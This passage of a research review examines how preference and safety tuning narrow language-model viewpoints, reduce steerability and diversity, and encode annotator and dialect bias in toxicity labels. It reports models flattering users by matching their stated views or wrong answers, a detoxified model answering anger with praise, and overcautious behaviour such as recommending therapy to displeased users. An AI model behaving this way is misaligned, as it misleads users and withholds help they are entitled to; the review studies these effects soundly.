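The 78% fall in diversity on contested-topic prompts applies to what Olmo 3 writes when nobody asks for a particular view. A narrow default viewpoint may do little harm if users can override it. For example, a model that usually suggests recipes with meat is still useful to a vegan if it suggests a bean stew when told about the diet. Dierking and colleagues call the narrowing of the default "default collapse" and the failure to adapt on request "steerability loss", and a model can have either without the other.

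### Whose opinions tuned models reflect

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how the US public and 60 demographic groups had responded. The base models most closely matched people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's tuned models more closely matched liberal, educated and well-off people.

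The tuned model text-davinci-003 leaned more liberal than OpenAI's base model davinci but represented the range of liberal opinion less well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.71 for agreement with very liberal Americans, while davinci scored 0.77. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it approved of Joe Biden almost every time, although Democrats disagree among themselves.

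Santurkar and colleagues asked models 500 contentious questions, telling them to answer as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but only modestly, and the models still matched some groups much better than others.

These commercial models differed in more than their tuning. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of tuning better by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Gemma, a Qwen and a Llama model. Each model received a description of a task and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had to predict the next answer. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On tests of general ability, also with examples, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Tuning therefore seems to have left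 the models able to use examples in general, but worse at adjusting to a person whose answers they would not have expected. Because the study compared finished models, it can't show which part of the tuning caused this.

### Simulated populations

Some researchers want to use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments, which requires the models to simulate people who differ from one another. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether models can do this, using five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had more preference training than the other. In four of the pairs, that training used preferences from AI rather than from people.

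Each model was used to simulate 150 people, and each simulated person was asked twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. The repeated question shows how much one person's answers vary. If two people's colours for "obligation" differ no more than one person's two colours do, the population amounts to one person answering at random. Human participants scored 15.82 on a measure of how much people differ beyond this variation, and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5, which is statistically significant but only 3% of the human score.

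The simulated people also judged similarities, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method uses these answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. For humans, the probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. It was lower for most models, and preference training reduced the models' probability by about 8 percentage points.

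The Gemma pair did not fit this pattern consistently. Murthy and colleagues also had to drop some models because of invalid answers, which left three complete pairs for the colours and four for the comparisons. Their results support a modest reduction in variety from preference training. In the colour test, the models also varied much less than people for other reasons. Giving the models a short biography of a person to imitate, with details such as age, home town and occupation, increased variety less than giving them unrelated or scrambled text.

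### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues tested directly whether training causes the loss of steerability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of a cultural value. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. There are six values:

- acceptance of hierarchy or a preference for equal standing
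- individual autonomy or loyalty to the group
- predictability or flexibility
- competition or care
- long-term or short-term thinking
- indulgence or restraint

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, so every combination of model, method and setting took twelve runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. To see whether the effects would spread, they held all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on five other topics, out of training.

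On these unseen questions, the researchers measured how often a model chose the trained side by default and how often they could steer it. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose each side when told to. The instruction was blunt and warned that any other answer was wrong.

Before SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default 50% of the time (necessarily, because the average covers runs in both directions). After SFT, it did so 100% of the time. Its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, mostly within 48 training steps of one question each. On work and family, topics that were not in the training data, it chose the trained side by default 99% of the time and its steerability fell to 1%. The model had apparently learned to favour one side of a value wherever it came up. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 changed in the same directions.

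The loss was much smaller when Llama-3.1 answered in its own words. A judge model scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the side in question. The model's default answers still moved towards the trained side, from 4.00 to 6.09. But when the researchers told it to take the opposite side, its score for that side fell only from 6.28 to 5.12, so it could still argue the opposing view, though less firmly. People mostly ask models for text, so this result is probably a better guide to what users would notice than the drop to 0.9% when the model picked answers from a list.

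A model with a narrow default can also remain largely steerable. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the trained side by default at every β tested, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (The paper gives the inverses of these β values and those below.) This is the most useful result for developers, because the larger β produced nearly the same default and left users able to override it.

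The results for RLHF on Llama-3.1 were less consistent. In multiple choice, steerability again fell faster when β was small. In free text, the drop in steerability depended on the length of training instead, and the final score for following instructions was higher at β = 0.001 (5.38) than at β = 0.1 (4.31). The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable here, since at every β these models put on average no more than 41% of their probability on the two answer letters. There was only one run per setting, so we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

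Dierking and colleagues also imitated disagreement among annotators by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table shows how often the model then chose the majority's side by default:

| Annotators | Stronger pull to the starting model (β = 0.2) | Weaker pull (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| Split 75–25 | 58% | 93% |
| Split 55–45 | 47% | 70% |

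When the penalty was weak, the quarter of annotations that went against the majority made no difference, because the reward model extended the majority's preference to nearly every question and training then amplified it. The result for the 55–45 split may understate the problem. That split implies a reward gap of 0.2, but the reward models were trained for only about seven steps and typically learned a gap of 0.01 or less. Better-fitted reward models would probably have moved the default further.

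### "Cannot" or "will not"

A model may fail to express a requested view because it cannot tell which answer fits that view, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a value and asked the model which of two answers expressed it, adding that the model's own preference was irrelevant. After SFT, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 recognised both sides fell from 76% to 11%. On most questions where the model failed to express a requested view, it also failed this recognition test. It much less often recognised a view but did not follow it.

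They then trained the narrowed Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, which is higher than before any training, and free-text steerability recovered fully. The models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions, but in the run that had favoured short-term thinking, this share fell to 35%.

The repair looks useful, but "cannot" probably overstates the failure. The recognition test has the same two-answer format as the original training, so a model that habitually picks the trained answer to any such question would fail the test without having lost any understanding. That would explain why the models could still argue for the other side in their own words, and why a small amount of training restored their performance. Dierking and colleagues also acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts resemble each other,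 so practice on one may have carried over to the other.

Results on the second dataset, US poll questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, fit the recognition explanation less well. SFT towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. If poor recognition were the main cause of poor steerability, steerability should have risen too. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

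### Holding the mix of viewpoints near a target

Recognition training leaves the narrow default in place. To prevent the default from narrowing, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target mix of viewpoints, q, and training then maximises the usual objective minus a second penalty, with weight λ, for letting the model's mix drift away from q. (The paper writes this weight as 1/η.) At the optimum, the share of each viewpoint s is

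p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = λ/(λ + β),

where p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose ordinary RLHF would make a model support closing the main street to cars in 98% of its replies, and the target is an even split. If λ equals β, support falls to 87.5%. If λ is nine times β, it falls to about 60%.

The second penalty changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Among replies that support the closure, training still shifts the model towards those with higher reward. If β shrinks towards zero while λ stays fixed, every viewpoint in the target keeps some share of the replies, though a large reward gap can make that share small.

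Unlike the theory, the practical version pools replies across prompts. One judge model decides which prompts involve the chosen value, another places each reply on a seven-point scale, and training compares the target with the overall mix of replies to those prompts. A model could therefore meet an even target by always supporting the street closure and always opposing a new car park, so users who asked only about the street would get one view.

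Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two runs on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for another:

| Rewarded side | Probability of that side by default | Value with a target mix | Distance from target (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 43% → 97% | Hierarchy | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individual or group | 1.12 → 0.67 |

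In both runs, the model earned more reward while its mix of answers moved closer to the target. The improvement in the second row came mainly from fewer neutral answers. Many of the questions also involved indulgence, so the reward partly conflicted with the target. The same judge scored replies during and after training, so the results are less convincing than independent ratings would be. Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

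### Should hateful views be hard to elicit?

Model developers want users to be able to elicit some views but not others. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority to give users and developers as much control as possible within fixed limits. According to the list of rules by level in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, users can change the default of presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, but they can't change the ban on hateful content directed at protected groups.

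A developer may want training to make a model harder to steer toward hateful persuasion. A civil default offers little protection if anyone can override it, and InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Santurkar and colleagues want models to represent more groups, but they also give racist views as an example of opinions that a model should perhaps not match.

However, a novelist may need a model to write a convincing bigot, and a history teacher may need a piece of propaganda for pupils to analyse. A moderator needs a model that can recognise a hateful argument even when it is politely worded. In the experiments with the six values, recognition and steerability fell and recovered together. If the same were true of hate, training a model never to express it could make the model worse at recognising it, and training the model to recognise it could make hateful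 text easier to elicit.

Training a model against hateful views could also affect how it expresses views that are not hateful. Training Llama-3.1 on questions about travel and education changed how it answered questions about work and family, so training against racist arguments about immigration might weaken a model's ability to make an ordinary case for lower immigration. The risk is probably greatest for closely related views. In Jo (2026), *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a small model learned to match the mix of people's answers to poll questions, and how far this carried over to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related.

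The closest evidence on disfavoured views comes from fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while another model scored their faithfulness to the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains, so most of the drop came with selfishness rather than malice. The models often replaced scheming with crude aggression, which reluctance to write insults can't explain. In one scene, two calculating rulers ended up in a shouting match. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they tested only finished models, not the same models before that training, and manipulative characters may just be harder to write.

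*AntiPaSTO* (2026) compares how well Olmo 3 can be steered at different stages of training by changing its internal activity rather than its prompt. In the instruction line, whose data included explicit safety examples, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.3 at the end of training. In the reasoning line, it rose from 4.2 to 6.4. The paper suggests that safety training may explain the difference, but the two lines also differed in much of their other data, and DPO lowered the score in both.

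The controlled experiments on the six values deliberately concern reasonable disagreements. In most runs, every training example favoured one side. The training data also had no examples of taking the other side on request, whereas commercial training includes a great many instructions of all kinds. The experiments show that spillover can happen, but they do not measure it for hate speech. Measuring that would require training a model against hateful arguments on a subject such as immigration, then testing how well it can still argue for the lawful, non-hateful policies that people with hateful views also tend to support.

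## Comparisons that separate harm training from other preference training

A test of whether training a model to avoid harmful text makes its writing less varied would compare two models that differ only in that training. Most studies instead compare a base model with a finished assistant. Besides discouraging harmful text, the assistant's developers have taught it to imitate certain replies, rewarded replies that people thought were good, and rewarded flattery, usually without meaning to. Any of these could have made it repetitive.

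Measuring the loss of diversity at each training stage doesn't separate these causes either. Developers use both imitation and preference training to teach models to avoid harm, as Meta did with Llama 2, and annotators may prefer a reply because it is at once more accurate, more flattering and more polite.

### A base model against a finished assistant

*Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (Mohammadi, 2024) attributes the loss of diversity to harm reduction. Its three experiments compare a Llama 2 base model with the chat version.

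In the first experiment, the base model and the chat model each invented customers one at a time and wrote their reviews of an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers had many nationalities and all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and their reviews ran from −0.75 to +0.97 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, and had only six personality types. Nearly all were women, many of them called Emily or Samantha, and almost all loved the machine.

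In the second experiment, both models continued the words "Grace Hopper was", about the American computer scientist. On a plot of embeddings, the chat model's continuations formed four clusters, while the base model's were scattered. Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's biographies and changed the start of its second sentence to "She was not". From there, the model wrote that she was not 9 but 114 when she died (she actually died at 85), then returned to its usual biography.

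In the third experiment, the models continued a sentence about the head of a startup, and Mohammadi calculated the entropy of the five most probable tokens at each step. The average entropy was lower for the chat model, which concentrated its probability on one or two tokens.

This is good evidence that the chat model is narrower. Mohammadi overstates it by suggesting that the model "can only describe Grace Hopper in four different ways", because the plotting method, t-SNE, can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The word "debiasing" is a bigger problem. The chat model had gone through SFT, safety distillation and RLHF, and Mohammadi notes that its reward combined a helpfulness model with a safety model. The experiments don't test any version from between these steps or measure whether the chat model was less toxic or biased than the base model.

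The results don't look much like debiasing either. A developer trying to remove bias probably wouldn't aim for customers who are nearly all women from three countries. Lukewarm reviews of a coffee machine are harmless, so their absence suggests a habit of pleasing people at least as much as caution.

### Rewarding low toxicity alone

Experiments that reward only low toxicity come closer to isolating harm training. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran several in *The Alignment Auditor* to test a method for inferring what reward a model had been trained on, which required models whose reward they knew. They trained six small models, with 70 million to about a billion parameters, to continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, with the usual KL penalty.

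The training cut the share of toxic continuations on a fixed set of high-risk prompts from between 12% and 26%, depending on the model, to 2% or less for most models.

Bou and colleagues also write that the models kept their "coherence and diversity". They read samples to check that the text was coherent and followed from the prompt, but they report no measure of diversity to support the rest of the claim.

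The KL divergence, which Bou and colleagues did track, could have helped show how much the training disturbed harmless text. Suppose that 26% of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic. Removing those and keeping the rest in proportion produces a divergence of −log 0.74, or 0.30. If a trained model writes nothing toxic, any divergence above 0.30 is exactly its distance from this ideal filtered model, and so measures the disturbance to harmless text. Such a disturbance doesn't always reduce variety, but a very small excess would make a large loss of variety unlikely. In these runs the divergence rose and then levelled off, except in the smallest model, which they suspect moved too far.

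The reward also gives a reason to expect some loss of diversity. It was the negative of the classifier's score, with no threshold below which all text counted as equally acceptable, so a slightly rude sentence could get a lower reward than a bland one even if neither was toxic. According to the formula for the optimum, such a reward makes the blandest harmless text more common and the rest less common.

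A few samples from a related test show how detoxification can go wrong. Bou and colleagues trained a Llama model with rewards inferred from pairs of ordinary and detoxified text. With the least reliable of these rewards, the model continued an angry complaint about white writers profiting from "our pain and trauma" with "Edit. And", which is nontoxic but incoherent. Better estimates of the reward made the text fluent again. They highlight one continuation of a highly toxic prompt as natural, and it begins "I love reading your work so much". These examples are too few to show a trend, but a model could get an excellent toxicity score by answering all anger with praise.

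Lee and colleagues, who used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic, did not measure variety either. These experiments show that training against toxicity alone can nearly eliminate toxic text, but they don't show how much it reduces the variety of harmless text.

### Lost variety without harm training

A different approach is to see how much variety disappears when the training has little to do with harm. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models separately on preferences about summaries, helpful answers and safety. (The same team compared the 13 versions of Olmo 3.) They used SFT and five preference methods:

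- DPO
- KTO, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad
- ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one stage
- RLHF with either of two algorithms, PPO and GRPO

The study measured diversity only for summaries, and only in Llama-3.1-8B, so the three training goals can't be compared. Comparing them could have shown directly whether safety training reduces variety more than quality training does.

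The results for summaries are still useful because the annotators chose the better summary of a Reddit post, and that choice seldom depends on avoiding offence. The table gives the average distance between embeddings of 16 summaries of the same news article.

| Summaries used for SFT | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of Reddit posts, by people | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
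| Of news articles, by people | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Of news articles, by a larger model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the first row, DPO removed nearly half of the SFT model's variety and KTO only about a tenth, so training on quality preferences alone can cause a large loss, depending on the method. The second row shows no loss, but DPO, KTO and ORPO also barely improved the summaries, which suggests that they changed the model very little.

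The lowest scores come from imitating a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. About 10% of the resulting summaries used the larger model's stock frame, "The article discusses" followed by what "the author" argues or advises, compared with about 0.2% of summaries written by people. In this row, PPO and GRPO ended with about three times the variety of the SFT model, so preference training doesn't always reduce variety.

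For safety, Karouzos and colleagues report only the share of replies that a moderation tool did not flag. Before training, 36% of Olmo 3's replies to requests involving cybercrime passed, and after SFT on safe replies from the larger model, 99.8% did. The larger model was instructed to acknowledge the user's need, decline firmly and suggest a safe alternative, which is close to a template. Given what imitating the same model did to summaries, the safe replies may well be very similar. If so, the loss of diversity would appear as an effect of SFT in a comparison of training stages, although the purpose of this SFT was to prevent harm. Uniform refusals to help with a crime are also much less worrying than uniform answers to harmless questions, and the safety scores can't show whether the first led to the second.

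The sameness of models' stories is also hard to explain as harm avoidance. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. Words from a list of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. The list includes the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used.

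A lighthouse setting does not make a story safer, so the obvious explanation is that training amplified a small set of examples. Harm avoidance could still have had an indirect effect, because Hamilton and Mimno also found that lighthouse stories are rare even among the stories used in post-training, many of which contain copyrighted characters or adult content. Suppose that 2% of the stories a model has learned to write are about lighthouses, 8% are other acceptable stories, and 90% contain material that the developer wants to avoid. Removing the 90% raises the lighthouse share from 2% to 20% without penalising any harmless stories. A slight preference for lighthouses could explain the rest of the increase.

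This is only a possibility, and copyright is a different concern from offence. Finding the words in preference data also doesn't prove that the data caused the habit. Retraining a model without the lighthouse stories would test whether it did, and retraining it without the penalty on adult content would test the indirect effect.

### Removing flattery and removing safety

Another way to look for a cause is to undo one part of a finished assistant's training. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, did this for sycophancy in two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They told each model to be sycophantic, collected its replies to 400 prompts, and then trained it to be less likely to give those replies without the instruction. At the same time, they trained it to preserve replies it had written when told not to be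 sycophantic.

When users stated their views before asking a question, the share of answers that matched those views fell from 90% to 49% in Llama and from 91% to 77% in Qwen. A small model trained to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit picked the new models' stories over the original models' stories 88.2% of the time for Llama and 70.45% for Qwen.

These win rates probably overstate the improvement. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the models' creative writing, Llama's score rose only from 40.2 to 42.0 and Qwen's from 31.1 to 34.2. The share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.35 for Llama but only from 0.37 to 0.38 for Qwen.

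It is also uncertain whether less flattery caused the improvement. In a more natural test, users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. After the training, the rate of agreement with the wrong answer fell from 41.0% to 38.7% for Llama and from 63.6% to 56.5% for Qwen. Llama's stories improved more, even though it became only slightly less likely to agree with a false claim. Ling and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and creativity across 30 saved versions of Llama, but both changed as training went on, so they could correlate this strongly without one causing the other. Ling and colleagues say they have not established a definite causal link.

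The control experiments are more relevant here because one of them targets safety. It used 400 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with the added instruction "You are a safe model". It then trained the chat models against the replies, which should make the models less safe. If harm avoidance had been limiting their creative writing, this training should have improved it.

| Replies that training made less likely | Llama: wins against original | Qwen: wins against original | Llama: Claude's score | Qwen: Claude's score |
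|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 40.2 | 31.1 |
| Flattering | 88.2% | 70.5% | 42.0 | 34.2 |
| Safe | 56.8% | 28.8% | 41.1 | 18.0 |
| Written as "a helpful assistant" | 4.5% | 46.2% | 20.3 | 18.3 |

Llama improved slightly and Qwen got much worse. This is weak evidence against the idea that harm avoidance generally suppresses creativity, because Ling and colleagues don't report whether the models became less safe or how varied their stories were. The last row also shows that training a model against its own ordinary replies can ruin its writing, so Qwen's decline may be damage from the training procedure, unrelated to safety.

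The method also suits flattery better than refusals. It gives the first 15 tokens of a reply a tenth or less of the normal weight, so the model can't succeed just by dropping openings like "You are absolutely right!" But a refusal usually comes in those first few words, so the training may have mostly affected the explanations that followed and left the tendency to refuse largely intact.

### How much of the loss comes from avoiding harm

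This evidence is not enough to estimate what percentage of the lost variety comes from harm training. It does show that a model can lose a lot of variety with little or no harm training, as happened with the summaries. In the experiment by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, text became more predictable while toxicity hardly changed. If annotators prefer typical text, that preference would also narrow what a model writes. But training against harm was clearly part of the reason Anthropic's early assistant recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Harm avoidance probably explains little of the sameness in summaries and coffee-machine reviews, and more of it in replies on sensitive subjects.

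A single percentage might not mean much anyway, because the causes can overlap. Here are some invented results for one base model after the same SFT, with four different sets of comparisons:

| Comparisons used in preference training | Effective number of harmless replies |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Quality only | 6 |
| Harm only | 8 |
| Quality and harm | 5.5 |

Harm training removes 2 replies when used alone but only 0.5 when added to quality training, because quality training has already removed much of what harm training would have. Harm training therefore accounts for 44% of the total loss of 4.5 replies if it is counted first, and 11% if quality training is counted first. The 0.5 figure is more useful to a developer who will train for quality anyway.

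Running this experiment would answer most of the question. Every version should start from the same base model and use the same preference method and β. People should write the SFT replies, because replies from an existing assistant could pass on its caution. One version should replace the harm comparisons with an equal number of extra quality comparisons, so that longer training can't explain a difference. The two replies in each harm comparison should be in the same dialect and about equally long and well written. Otherwise the model could learn to avoid a dialect, length or style instead of harm.

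One version of the model should also learn from the best answers to hostile requests, as Bai and colleagues recommended, to test whether the way annotators choose affects diversity. If that version were equally civil but more varied, the loss of variety would come from how the developers had collected the comparisons, and they could avoid it.

Researchers should measure both toxicity and harmless variety in every version. Human raters should judge toxicity, at least on a sample, because a classifier may share the reward model's mistakes. To measure variety, raters would remove the harmful replies to each prompt, and the researchers would then calculate the effective number of different replies among the rest. The prompts should include some far from any harm, such as a story about a gardener, and some close to it, such as political satire or a crime novel. If harm training reduced variety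 only in the second group, it would be affecting harmless writing on subjects close to harm. If it also reduced variety in the gardener stories, it would have made the model more cautious in general.

This experiment would not require a large company, because Anthropic has published its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Researchers could start by using them to train some open models for helpfulness alone and others for both, as Bai and colleagues did with their assistants. They could then ask each model for a hundred harmless stories.

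## Annotation studies and dialect tests: whose language is judged offensive

In the worked example with satire and dialect, annotators found a harmless dialect a little distasteful. Research on annotators, toxicity classifiers and reward models shows how realistic that assumption is. Most of this research is about either LGBTQ+ slang or African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

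### Who finds a text offensive

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swearing, and no post combined these features. The raters then answered questions about their beliefs. For the anti-Black posts, the ratings correlated with the raters' attitudes as follows:

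| Rater's attitude | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Values the freedom to offend | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |

A rater's race mattered much less. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, and their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

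The correlation with racist beliefs is partly circular. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist. This is also a practical problem, because an annotator's opinion of a claim can decide whether it is labelled toxic.

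The pattern reversed for AAE posts, which conservative raters and those who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to rate as toxic, although the posts were about things like expensive trainers and cutting off false friends. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues also compared the raters with Perspective API, whose scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs better than those of people who scored low.

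### What an average hides

Most toxicity datasets combine a few ratings into one label per text. In this invented example, six people rate three posts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive). They belong to three groups of two, and the members of each group always agree. The ratings differ in the same direction as in Sap and colleagues' findings, but the differences are exaggerated.

| Post | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
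|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless joke in AAE | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swearing about a late bus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A politely worded racist claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

All three posts get the same label, so a model trained on the averages can't learn that the first post bothers only people who dislike the dialect, or that the third bothers group C most. The averages also depend on who is in the pool. If each group's ratings stay the same but the pool has four raters from group A and one from each of the others, the joke's average rises to 3 and the racist claim's falls to 1.5, so the joke is scored as twice as offensive.

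Preference data usually contain even less information. At OpenAI, a single contractor judged most pairs of replies, so the data can't show whether anyone else would have disagreed.

### Reclaimed slurs

A common proposal is to have members of the affected group label the text. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group have adopted as terms of solidarity or pride. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women in AI. Each annotator labelled 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed: the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word. Among other things, they judged whether the use was derogatory. They also judged whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming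 that the author didn't.

The table shows how much they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

| Question | n-word | Anti-gay slur | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Which kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
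| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The lowest figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because alpha measures only agreement beyond chance. If annotators want to report nearly every use of the n-word by an outsider, they will agree most of the time, but the agreement expected by chance will also be high. This explanation fits the other rows less well. In interviews with seven of the annotators, upbringing and personal history explained some of the differences. One trans interviewee saw the anti-gay slur as something for gay men to reclaim and did not use it. Other differences came from missing context. One annotator took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as an allusion to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

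Chance and colleagues then compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. Perspective gives a text the same score whoever wrote it, so it can't match both sets of judgements. The average gap was 0.30 when annotators imagined an author from the group and 0.22 when they imagined an outsider. For the n-word, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14. Perspective scored no post containing the word below 0.40, in effect treating every author as an outsider. For the b-word, which is now common in advertising and brand names, the gap was slightly smaller for authors from the group.

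There were few annotators, all from networks of people interested in AI, so these numbers don't represent the views of Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women in general. They do show that recruiting annotators from the right group isn't enough to produce reliable labels.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, found much more agreement. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, turned 109 of them into templates, and inserted eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated 15.5% of the resulting texts as harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. For authors from the group, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time.

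The instructions produced part of this contrast. The definition of harm given to the annotators counted using a slur as an insult or stereotyping a minority as harmful only if an outsider did it. Chance and colleagues asked for a personal judgement instead. An explicit rule makes labels more consistent, but only because it decides in advance a question that members of the group disagree about.

The automated systems did badly. Dorn and colleagues tested the toxicity classifiers Perspective and Detoxify and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Among 464 texts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, annotators considered only 5% of those flagged by GPT-3.5 and 8% of those flagged by Perspective to be harmful. These percentages overstate how often the systems would fail in ordinary use, because very few of the 464 texts were harmful and the researchers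 had picked the original tweets partly for their high toxicity scores from Detoxify. But the systems clearly relied on the slur more than on the sentence around it. When the language models had no information about the author, which slur a text contained accounted for at least 19% of the variation in their scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' judgements.

This matters for training because some developers use a language model in place of human annotators. A model that reacts to slurs without regard to context would give a low score to a reply that quotes a slur to object to it, or to a story in which a drag performer uses one affectionately.

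### Early warnings from detoxified models

A biased judgement affects what a model writes only if training passes it on. The first evidence that this happens comes from methods that predate RLHF's spread. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), the researchers applied four of them to the medium-sized GPT-2:

- further training on non-toxic comments
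- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes
- GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text
- filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets by real people. They left out filtering, which doesn't change the model's own probabilities. A large increase in perplexity suggests that the model has become worse at understanding and producing that kind of language. Under PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in White-aligned English, the variety typical of white Americans' tweets, and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

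The gap for AAE widened as Xu and colleagues steered the model more strongly. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE tweets as on translations of the same tweets into White-aligned English. As they increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400, which means the model gave a typical token in the AAE version about one four-hundredth of the probability it gave a typical token in the translation. Few developers would want a model steered this strongly, but smaller increases in strength also widened the gap, and the same was true of the other methods.

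Crowdworkers compared the models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 White-aligned half-tweets with continuations by the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the model more likely to change the subject, and they harmed quality more when the prompt was in AAE.

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labeled comments that all four methods rely on. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for rudeness. Abusive comments also tend to be about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. Steering a model away from text the classifier flags therefore also steers it away from AAE and from writing about minorities.

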